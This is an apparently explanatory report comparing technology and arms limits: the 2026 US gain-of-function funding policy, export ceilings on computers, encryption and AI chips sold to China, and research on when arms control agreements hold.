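Most of the outcomes in the first condition are changes from the agent's starting point, so even a mild microbe can meet that condition if it becomes slightly worse. The second condition depends on how bad the result could be for society, which keeps a large amount of ordinary microbiology out of the ban. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh possible harm against benefits for vaccines and other medical countermeasures, but the footnote gives no method for doing so.

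Research that only "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes, with the same possible consequences, falls into a separate category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government can still fund after an outside review. Under the policy, "potential" means that experts would generally expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

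The policy treats computer work more leniently. Scientists may use federal money to design new forms of a biological agent with software, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. An interagency group will monitor developments where AI and biology meet, Nextgov reported in *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*.

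### Reviews, audits and foreign work

Under the 2026 policy, the lead scientist must first state in writing whether a proposal meets either definition. An official at the scientist's institution certifies that the application is truthful. If the research may be dangerous, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts prepare a first analysis of its risks and benefits.

If the agency is seriously considering the proposal, the committee and the scientist must prepare a fuller assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must change the experiment so that it involves no dangerous gain-of-function research. Better equipment alone cannot make a prohibited experiment acceptable, although it allowed many riskier experiments under the containment levels of the 1970s.

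An independent review body shared by all the funding agencies then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and the funding agency makes the final decision. In a public health or agricultural emergency, or where the work is critical to national security, the review can take 30 days or less. This partly settles the argument that Nickels described, because the policy allows a faster review on national security grounds but not a general waiver from the ban.

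The new body can also look at projects that scientists have declared safe, which the 2017 panel could not do unless an agency referred them. Agencies must send it the scientists' declarations, and each year it may randomly audit up to 25 percent of those that declare a project safe. At that maximum rate, a scientist who files four false declarations has about a one-in-three chance of escaping every audit (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The policy sets no minimum rate, and a lower rate would make escape more likely.

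The institution reviews approved projects at least once a year. If a scientist finds that an experiment may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop work immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

Separate rules apply to research abroad. The government will not fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, or research elsewhere outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. This ban applies however harmless the experiment is. Officials had 120 days to publish the list of entities of concern. For other countries with weak oversight, an agency must assess the risks before it funds work that could threaten public health or security.

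### Penalties and private money

A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government may treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the employer. Universities therefore have a reason to monitor their staff, since a violation in one laboratory could cause others to lose their grants.

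The policy also adds a legal risk, because grant recipients must accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The term comes from the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Violators can owe three times the government's loss, and whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. A false declaration about an experiment could therefore lead to a fraud case as well as the loss of a grant, though courts would still decide whether a particular statement was material.

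Privately funded research remains legal. Suppose three laboratories want to do the same experiment, which federal money may not fund. The first has a federal grant and cannot use it for the work. The second is at a university that receives federal life sciences funding, but a private foundation would pay for the experiment. It can go ahead, but the university must report the work to its main federal life sciences funder every year. The third belongs to a company that takes no federal money. The government only "strongly encourages" the company to adopt similar checks and warns that not doing so may affect its chances of federal funding later.

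The administration acknowledges this gap in a footnote to the policy, which says that stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation. An interagency group will consider rules for private work. The limit constrains universities that depend on federal grants far more than companies that never expect to apply for them.

### A limit still waiting for its rules

The policy set deadlines of October 18, 2026, for creating the review body and November 17 for agencies to issue guidance. Another passage gives departments 180 days to issue guidance, until January 16, 2027.

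NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant recipients, says that projects NIH flagged in 2025 will remain paused until the guidance and the review body are in place. NIH will then lift the suspension and send potentially dangerous projects through the new process. In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* (2026), a running list of regulatory changes, still listed NIH's guidance as pending. By then, some scientists had waited more than a year to learn whether their work was prohibited.

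NIH has also proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines, the successors to the 1976 rules, with a biosafety policy that would cover a wider range of hazardous research. The public comment period on the draft closed in October 2026.

### Lists of pathogens or forecasts of harm

The government describes the 2026 policy as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. The 2012 review policy started from a list of 15 agents. The 2014 pause covered research on a few viruses if the work was expected to have certain effects. The new policy can apply to any biological agent, depending on what the experiment might do.

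For example, a laboratory might study a virus that causes mild illness in one farm animal and is on no official list. To test a vaccine, the scientists want the virus to infect a second species, and they expect it to adapt to that species.

Under the list, nobody has to review the project. Under the new policy, the scientists are seeking the fifth outcome, a change in the species a virus can infect, so the decision depends on whether the adapted virus could cause serious harm. Reviewers applying the policy in good faith could treat the project differently. One who expects the virus to spread through herds and disrupt trade would say the policy prohibits the experiment. One who expects it to continue to cause only mild illness would say the policy does not apply. A third might ask whether the vaccine's benefits outweigh the harm.

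| Project | Rule based on a list of pathogens | Rule based on expected effects |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting an unlisted, mild animal virus to a second species | No review | Outside the rules or prohibited, depending on the forecast of harm |
| Testing whether a disinfectant kills a listed pathogen | Review | No special review |
| Trying to make a listed human pathogen spread more easily | Review | Prohibited if it could cause serious harm |

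A list of organisms is easier to apply than a test of expected effects because an auditor can check which organism a laboratory is using. But a list misses new pathogens and restricts harmless work on old ones. A test of expected effects can cover a virus that nobody has discovered yet, but it relies on a scientist's forecast, which is much harder to audit. The duty to stop and report helps because it relies on a result instead of a forecast, but it applies only after an experiment has produced a more dangerous organism.

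Wain-Hobson prefers the broader approach. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he argues that no number of lists could cover everything biology might produce, and he welcomes case-by-case review of the gray areas. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for deciding what meets the definition. Without such criteria, reviewers will disagree about similar projects, and scientists will not know which experiments are worth proposing.

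A bill in Congress combines the two approaches. *H.R. 1864* (2025) lists high-consequence pathogens and would let a new board add others by majority vote. It leaves out seasonal flu unless someone has altered the virus with genetic sequences from a listed pathogen. The bill also lists risky kinds of research, such as making a pathogen spread more easily in humans, and the board could add to that list. This approach keeps most of the clarity of a fixed list, but a new danger would not be covered until the board added it.

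### What microbiologists fear losing

The American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad categories would hurt the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota infectious-disease center that publishes news, that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

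The concern about surveillance is that warnings may come later without experiments to show which changes in a virus are dangerous. When health agencies find a new strain in animals, they can compare its genes with changes that scientists have already linked to spread in mammals. Vaccine developers also sometimes need to adapt a virus to laboratory animals, or test whether a changed virus can escape the immunity that a vaccine provides. Both kinds of work can lead to outcomes on the government's list.

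The policy says that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or medical countermeasures. This should protect vaccine production and testing that do not make a virus more dangerous. It gives less assurance to scientists whose method involves producing one of the listed outcomes. The footnote about weighing benefits might help them, but nobody will know how much until the review body has decided some cases.

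Other critics focus on the vague wording. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill" on infectious-disease research in general. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said officials could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

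The penalties could worsen the effects of this vagueness. Because a scientist who wrongly declares a project safe risks five years without federal funding, many will stay well away from the boundary, including some whose work the government would have approved. This would reduce dangerous research, but it would also prevent useful studies, and nobody could count them because scientists would never propose them.

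Brenna Doran, an infection-control specialist and consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), said the government should identify the gap that another oversight committee would fill. Under the earlier system, funding agencies decided which of their own projects needed outside review. The 2026 policy addresses that gap by letting a separate body check those decisions.

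### The case for a law

Many who want tighter control think a funding condition can never be enough, since a dangerous virus is just as dangerous if a company or foundation pays for the experiment. A 2024 New York Times opinion article praised the Biden policy as the clearest set of rules in the world for this research, but urged Congress to extend it to all such work regardless of who paid, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

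Others object to letting agencies that fund research also regulate it. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that some researchers wanted an independent agency to decide on risky experiments, while others warned that strict rules could get in the way of useful science. Only Congress could create an agency with authority independent of the departments that fund the work. H.R. 1864 would give these decisions to an independent board, but the board would control only federal funding, so it would not cover private laboratories.

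The 2026 policy makes a law somewhat less urgent. Its review body can check agencies' decisions, and the government will learn about much of the private work at universities through its reporting rules. But the review body's recommendations do not bind the agencies, and because the current administration created it, a future president could abolish it as easily as Trump replaced the 2024 system. The rules also do not cover private laboratories that never seek federal money.

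Supporters of a law have the better argument on coverage and permanence, but the definition is still untested, which is a reason to wait. If Congress wrote the 2026 wording into law and it covered the wrong experiments, correcting it would take another act of Congress. The recombinant DNA rules were slow to change even though an agency could revise them on its own.

### Why the limit came back

The government lifted the pause in 2017 because case-by-case review could replace it and let the stopped projects resume. NIH's leaders also valued the research, and the pause had stopped only a few projects. No dramatic discovery had shown that the experiments were safe, whereas NIH had relaxed its recombinant DNA rules partly because new evidence had reduced scientists' fears.

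The limit returned because of the Covid pandemic. Trump administration officials say the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, and US grants had supported research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The May 2025 order referred to foreign research likely to cause another pandemic, and NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said the new limit would let the public refuse such risks.

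Covid's origin remains disputed. The CIA said in January 2025 that a lab leak was more likely, but with low confidence. Axios reports that many researchers either see too little evidence for a leak or believe the virus came naturally from an animal market. A lab accident could cause a pandemic even if Covid began in nature, so the case for limiting dangerous experiments does not depend on the answer. But the administration tied its policy closely to the leak theory, so a change in the evidence or in the party in power could weaken support for the limit.

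These limits were easy to reverse because they worked through funding, which the White House and its agencies could restrict or restore without a new law from Congress. In little more than a decade, they paused funding, restored it under a review system, wrote a broader system, suspended research again and announced a prohibition. Each administration could respond quickly to a new fear or complaint, but scientists planning projects that take years had to guess which rules would apply when they finished.

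## Limits that technology outgrows: export ceilings on computers and AI chips

Export ceilings limit how powerful a computer or AI chip companies may sell abroad, but an American company can still make one as powerful as it likes and sell it at home, and a foreign country can try to make its own. As the technology improves, a fixed ceiling soon restricts ordinary products, so the government has to keep raising it.

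### Computers in the 1990s

In January 1996 the US government raised the performance level above which exporters of high-performance computers needed a license, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO, 1998), which audits the government for Congress. Regulators measured a computer's "composite theoretical performance" in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated it from the processors' specifications, without having to run the machine. GAO's *Export Controls* explains that a higher figure meant more raw speed in principle, but did not show how fast a computer would run a particular program.

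The government also sorted countries into four tiers. It essentially prohibited exports to tier 4, the countries it accused of supporting terrorism. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a license to sell any tier 3 buyer a computer above 7,000 MTOPS. For computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, they needed one only if the buyer was involved with the military or with weapons proliferation.

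In that middle band, exporters decided for themselves whether a buyer was military. In 1997 companies shipped several computers without a license to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military buyer in China, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Congress then required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before such sales. Officials visited some computers after delivery, but GAO found that these visits confirmed a machine's location but not its use.

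### Ordinary machines catch up

The government then raised the threshold repeatedly. The table shows the levels for tier 3 countries such as Russia and China.

| Date | Level above which exporters needed a license (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| Just before January 2002 | 85,000 |
| Announced January 2002 | 190,000 |

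The civilian level rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. According to GAO, officials raised it because they believed computers at the old levels had become too widely available for anyone to control their export.

To justify the 2002 increase, the Bush administration told Congress that powerful new servers, mostly with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, would soon be widely available. It also argued that other countries would sell such machines if the United States did not, and that buyers could link many small computers to rival a supercomputer, IT World Canada reported. GAO replied that the increases "were not adequately justified" and that the administration had relied too heavily on evidence from the computer industry.

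The strongest argument was about linked computers. If the limit is 7,000 MTOPS, a buyer can legally import ten computers of 6,000 each and link them for a theoretical total of 60,000. Passing data between the computers slows them down, but only slightly for work that divides into independent parts. GAO had recommended that officials consider rating each computer at the highest level its owner could expand it to, or requiring physical changes that would prevent upgrades. According to GAO, the agencies examined neither option.

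The thresholds came under pressure mainly because ordinary components were getting faster. Foreign competition was a weaker reason, at least at first. In the late 1990s, subsidiaries of American manufacturers dominated the overseas market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. Two of the three main Japanese competitors told GAO that they sold nothing to tier 3 countries.

GAO's deeper criticism was that the government had never said which security interests the controls protected at each level of performance. GAO's 1999 report *Computer Export Controls* contained some of the necessary information, listing both the speeds of computers coming onto the market and the speeds that supported military uses. Officials could have kept the limit below the speeds needed for the most important of those uses for as long as possible. Instead they mostly raised it to keep up with the market,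 so it was hard to tell what each increase gave up in security.

### A new formula in 2006

On April 24, 2006, the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance (Bureau of Industry and Security, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance*, 2006). The change carried out a December 2005 agreement of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls (Justia, *Industry and Security Bureau April 24, 2006*, 2006).

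The old formula measured general theoretical speed, which had become a poor way to tell supercomputers from commercial servers. The new one counts only high-precision calculations (64 bits or more), the kind that scientific simulations need. It also multiplies peak speed by 0.9 for the vector processors typical of specialized supercomputers and by 0.3 for other processors. An ordinary computer has to be three times as fast to reach the same limit.

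This made the measure more accurate, but computers kept improving. By the early 2020s, one limit under the new formula was 29 trillion weighted calculations per second and was about to rise to 70 trillion, according to a comment printed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). GAO also kept objecting to how officials justified the limits. Its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (June 2006) found that the president's report did not fully meet the requirements Congress set in 1998.

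### Encryption keys

In the 1990s, the United States also limited the strength of encryption in exported software. An encryption key is a secret number, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Companies could generally export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, while American customers could buy the same products with 128-bit keys. Unlike the computer thresholds, this cap was meant to keep foreign users' messages readable to American intelligence agencies.

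Faster computers also made the keys permitted for export too weak to protect honest customers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. By then foreign companies were selling stronger products, programmers were publishing strong encryption online, and internet businesses needed it. In January 2000 the U.S. government let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a technical review.

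### The two limits of October 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, applied a ceiling to AI chips on October 7, 2022. It wanted to keep China from using advanced computing for weapons design, military decisions and surveillance, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

The new control covered a chip only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, which the bureau calculated by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with chips other than memory, according to ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Both quantities matter for training large AI models because developers divide the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange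 results. If the connections are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting.

Exporters needed a license to sell such chips to China, which officials would normally refuse. The rule also covered some chips made abroad with American technology. The bureau restricted chip-making equipment at the same time, so that China could not easily replace the chips it could no longer buy.

The bureau gave companies very little notice. It later told critics that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. By contrast, the nuclear powers had allowed themselves almost two years of unrestricted testing before their 150-kiloton limit took effect.

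### A chip and its export version

Officials apparently based both limits on the A100, a data center chip made by the American company Nvidia, as the naval powers had based theirs on the newest battleships. Nvidia lists the chip at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 is 4,992, 4 percent over the processing limit. Its connections to other chips carried 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the other limit.

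In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, a version of its A100 chip for export to China. It had the same processing performance, but Nvidia cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second. Because the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, the A800 needed no license. Nvidia did the same with its next chip, the H100, cutting the connection speed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 in the export version, the H800. The designers of treaty warships had also exploited definitions, but the chip designers did so openly and with accurate figures.

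In October 2023 the bureau changed the rule. It had learned that chips outside the controls could provide "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It dropped the connection speed and kept the 4,800 limit on processing, now called total processing performance (TPP), with a clearer method of calculation:

TPP = 2 × M × L

where M is the number of combined multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and L is the length of each operation in bits. The factor of two is there because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. For the A100 and A800, that gives 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992 again. Both chips now needed a license.

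The bureau also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could replace one chip of 4,800 TPP with three of 1,600. Under the new rule, the strictest control also covered data center chips of 1,600 TPP or more if their density was at least 5.92.

A data center chip with a TPP of 1,600 on 250 square millimeters of silicon has a performance density of 6.4, so the strictest control applies. Spreading the same performance over 550 square millimeters lowers the density to 2.9 and the chip escapes the controls, but each chip costs more to make. The density limit thus raises the cost of getting around the controls with many less powerful chips, the method that had weakened the computer thresholds of the 1990s.

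Exporters of chips just below the strictest limits had to notify the government and wait 25 days for a response. These were data center chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia responded with the H20. Its reported TPP was 2,368, just over 1 percent below 2,400, and its density was about 2.9, below 3.2.

| Chip | Processing performance (TPP) | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Under the 2022 limits | Density | Under the 2023 limits |
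|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | License: reaches both | 6.0 | License |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No license: reaches only the processing limit | 6.0 | License |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No license: reaches only the connection limit | 2.9 | No license or notice |

The H20 was far slower than the H100 at raw calculation, but it kept fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. The 2023 rule did not limit memory speed. The US government imposed a license requirement on the H20 in April 2025, then said in July that it would grant the licenses.

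### From chips to rented computing power

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

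In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. A rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) still required a license for chips above the 2023 limits, but officials would now consider applications case by case if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The H200's TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the level that had previously made refusal likely. The new ceiling was again set to fit existing products. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

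The January rule also had conditions unrelated to speed. A company could ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

By May 2026 the bureau had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips requested for companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). But in July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

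China was also holding imports back. In August it let in some chips for the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent, under its own case-by-case licenses. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

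Chinese companies could still rent time on American chips in other countries. The bureau described this practice in its 2023 rule and asked for advice on how to regulate it, then regulated it in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Sellers now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

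The original rule capped the performance of each chip but not the number a customer could use. The new limit applies to total computing power, so using slower chips does not avoid it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the total also covers data centers that share work over a network, and that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies.

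A customer might still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. The sites could not exchange data quickly enough to train one large model well, but they could run finished models or many small experiments.

The November rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule and required licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The day after the rule took effect, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further limits on selling older Nvidia chips to China were needed.

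### Do export ceilings buy time?

Delaying China's production of comparable chips is enough to justify the chip controls if the United States and its allies use the time well. The bureau said in 2023 that it had targeted items China needed but did not make itself. A skeptic who wrote to the bureau expected China to produce advanced chips eventually, but "at significant cost and on a slower timeline". Requests to sell Chinese-linked companies 3.4 million chips two generations behind Nvidia's newest suggest that Chinese products had not fully replaced such chips by early 2026.

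Critics reply that the limits mainly changed what companies designed and where customers bought. For about a year, the A800 and H800 gave Chinese developers nearly the same training ability as the chips they could not buy. The bureau acknowledged in 2023 that its restrictions might give Chinese producers an opening. By August 2026, Chinese-made chips had cornered their home market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that keeping American companies out would help their Chinese rivals.

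It is hard to say how much of this shift the controls caused, because China already intended to lead the world in AI by 2030 and would have supported its own chipmakers anyway. But the controls gave it a stronger reason to do so, and the effect outlasted the strictest limits. When the United States allowed H200 sales, China restricted the imports to protect demand for its own chips, which shows that lifting an export ceiling may not bring back lost customers.

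The argument that export ceilings can gain time is still stronger for AI chips than it was for the computers of the 1990s. The thresholds of that decade covered machines that buyers could assemble from ordinary parts. Few companies can make leading AI chips, and the controls on manufacturing equipment make it harder for new ones to catch up.

How much the time is worth depends on what a buyer cannot do without the restricted chips, and the government has said little about that for its latest ceiling. The January 2026 rule names two products that fall below the ceiling but does not identify any military use that they would be too slow to support. GAO criticized the computer thresholds for the same omission about 25 years earlier.

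## What research says about when limits hold

The United States could set and change its export ceilings alone because the buyers never had to agree to them. Rival states that want to limit each other need an agreement, and they seldom reach one. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2 percent of its output, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Rivals could in principle negotiate the settlement that arming would have produced and save the money. Coe and Vaynman asked why they usually don't.

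Coe and Vaynman think the fear of secret cheating only partly explains why rivals often fail to agree on arms limits. A state can let its rival's inspectors look, and with enough access they would catch cheating at once, so neither side would have to trust the other. But inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how well the state has defended it. A state that opens up enough to prove its compliance may therefore make itself easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

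### A two-state example

In their model, state B might arm and state A watches it. A offers B a reward for not arming, such as better terms in a dispute. The deal works only if B expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain. Leaving out the model's discount on future benefits, the condition is

(p + d × (1 − p)) × R ≥ p × G − c

where p is the chance that a secret program produces a weapon in a given period, d is the chance that A detects a program that has not yet succeeded, and R is the largest reward A can afford. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished it, and c is the program's cost. The first bracket is the chance that B loses the reward, either because it has a new weapon that everyone can see or because A catches it earlier.

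Suppose G is 100, c is 2, p is 10 percent and R is 20. B can expect to gain 0.1 × 100 − 2, or 8, by cheating. To deter B, A needs at least a 40 percent chance of taking back the reward of 20. That requires a detection rate, d, of at least one-third.

Suppose a deal works only if A would detect at least 33 percent of secret programs. If A's satellites and spies would detect 40 percent, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. If they would detect only 15 percent, B has to admit inspectors, who will also learn about its defenses. Suppose also that above a detection rate of 60 percent, A would know so much that it would do better to attack than to keep the deal. Any level of access that gives a rate between 33 and 60 percent then suits both states. But if B keeps its weapons plants next to its air-defense headquarters, A might learn too much at 25 percent. No level of access would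 then satisfy both states, and they would arm or fight although both would have preferred a deal.

Coe and Vaynman also point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a cheater gains less from a few extra weapons than from its first ones. If G in the example fell to 60 and nothing else changed, A would need to detect only about 11 percent of secret programs, which its satellites and spies could do.

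The trade-off is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and for states that keep other secrets in the same places. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

### The trade-off in practice

The model helps explain why the powers limited large warships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any battleship under construction from one source or another. Limits on aircraft were harder to check because factories could switch from civilian to military production. Inspectors had checked such limits in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to let them in because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. It feared that France would lose faith in British protection if it found out.

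Coe and Vaynman note that the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Such a ban would have been easier to check, but it would have done enormous damage to their economies. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe this as a general dilemma, since almost all technology has both civilian and military uses.

The warship case fits the theory better for limits on numbers than for limits on weight, because foreign observers could count ships but not weigh them. The Admiralty accepted this uncertainty about weight because it thought small excesses mattered little and large ones would be noticeable.

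Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid weapons work and protected him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman go too far when they say that the Iraq War would not have happened without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting Hussein, given how much else the United States wanted in Iraq.

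The United States and the Soviet Union got around the problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. In the early 1980s the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later proposed monitoring a single production plant with a sensor. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, looked the same from outside as a permitted one, the SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, without having to examine the missile's design.

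Domestic politics is the main rival explanation. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament institute at Uppsala University in Sweden, argues that agreements depend most on whether anyone at home is willing to make sacrifices to keep them. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic quarrels are fierce because neither state will accept enough monitoring to satisfy the other's hawks. Their argument does not explain the end of the Iran deal, which the United States left while inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept to its enrichment limits. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off better explains which agreements states make than how those agreements end.

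Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can also lead rivals to make agreements, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

### When states want a limit and can keep it

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Lamberth and Scharre separate whether states want a limit from whether they can make it work. How much states want a limit depends on how useful the weapon is and how horrible or destabilizing it seems. Governments have largely given up poison gas but kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are so much more useful.

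A limit is workable when the rule is clear, armed forces can follow it, states can see whether others comply, and only a few states' consent matters. The armed forces' ability to follow the rule is easy to overlook. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. The "whoops" clause for nuclear tests protected the 150-kiloton limit from similar accidents.

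Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans usually work better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Caps always allow something, but the failed rules they cite are mostly for wartime, such as those on submarines and bombing. They note that complicated American–Soviet limits worked because only two states had to agree and the limits applied in peacetime, as did most of the caps in the cases above.

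To support their point about fear of retaliation, Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same.

### How many agreements had inspectors

Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their level of oversight. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. By their count, states made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a successor.

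These figures are a rough guide. The team produced them at a two-day research event. Its definition of verification requires an independent body, but it counts the SALT agreements of the 1970s as verified even though each superpower checked the other with its own satellites. The INF treaty doesn't fit the definition either, because the two governments inspected each other.

*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), another product of that event, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections started automatically. START I, an American–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.7. The Iran deal scored 48.8, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scored 18.8. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average, but politics explained the exceptions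 better than danger did.

A high score describes an agreement's design and does not predict how long it will last. Iran's limits held for about three and a half years. The Antarctic Treaty, which scored only 17.4, has kept military bases off the continent for decades because few states want them there. Weak verification is dangerous when states are more tempted to break the limits. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a huge secret biological weapons program after signing the convention that banned it.

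### Five conditions and eight cases

Taken together, this research suggests that a cap is more likely to hold if:

1. others can see a breach;
2. checking costs the inspected party little, especially in secrets;
3. few parties can make the technology;
4. the parties have little to gain by exceeding the limit;
5. they have a way to revise the rule as circumstances change.

In the table, each cap gets one point for each condition it met and half a point for each one it partly met. The scores are judgments, and another reader could reasonably change several of them by half a point.

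| Limit | Breaches visible | Checking costs little | Few producers | Little to gain | Can be revised | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warships | Partly: observers could count ships but not weigh them | Yes: no inspectors | Yes: five main naval powers | No: battleships were the measure of sea power | Yes: new conferences and escalator clauses | 3.5 | Lasted 14 years, with cheating on weight; Japan left |
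| Nuclear test yield | Partly: only large breaches stood out | Yes: seismic stations worked from abroad | Yes: two states | Partly: the largest warheads were mostly finished, but Soviet ministries wanted bigger tests | Partly: new checking rules took until 1990 | 3.5 | No proven deliberate breach; both sides later stopped testing |
| AI chips for China | Partly: chip speeds are public, but remote use is hard to trace | Yes: officials check specifications | Yes: few firms make leading chips | No: Chinese developers want them | Yes: officials rewrote the rules several times | 3.5 | Export versions weakened it; Washington then raised it |
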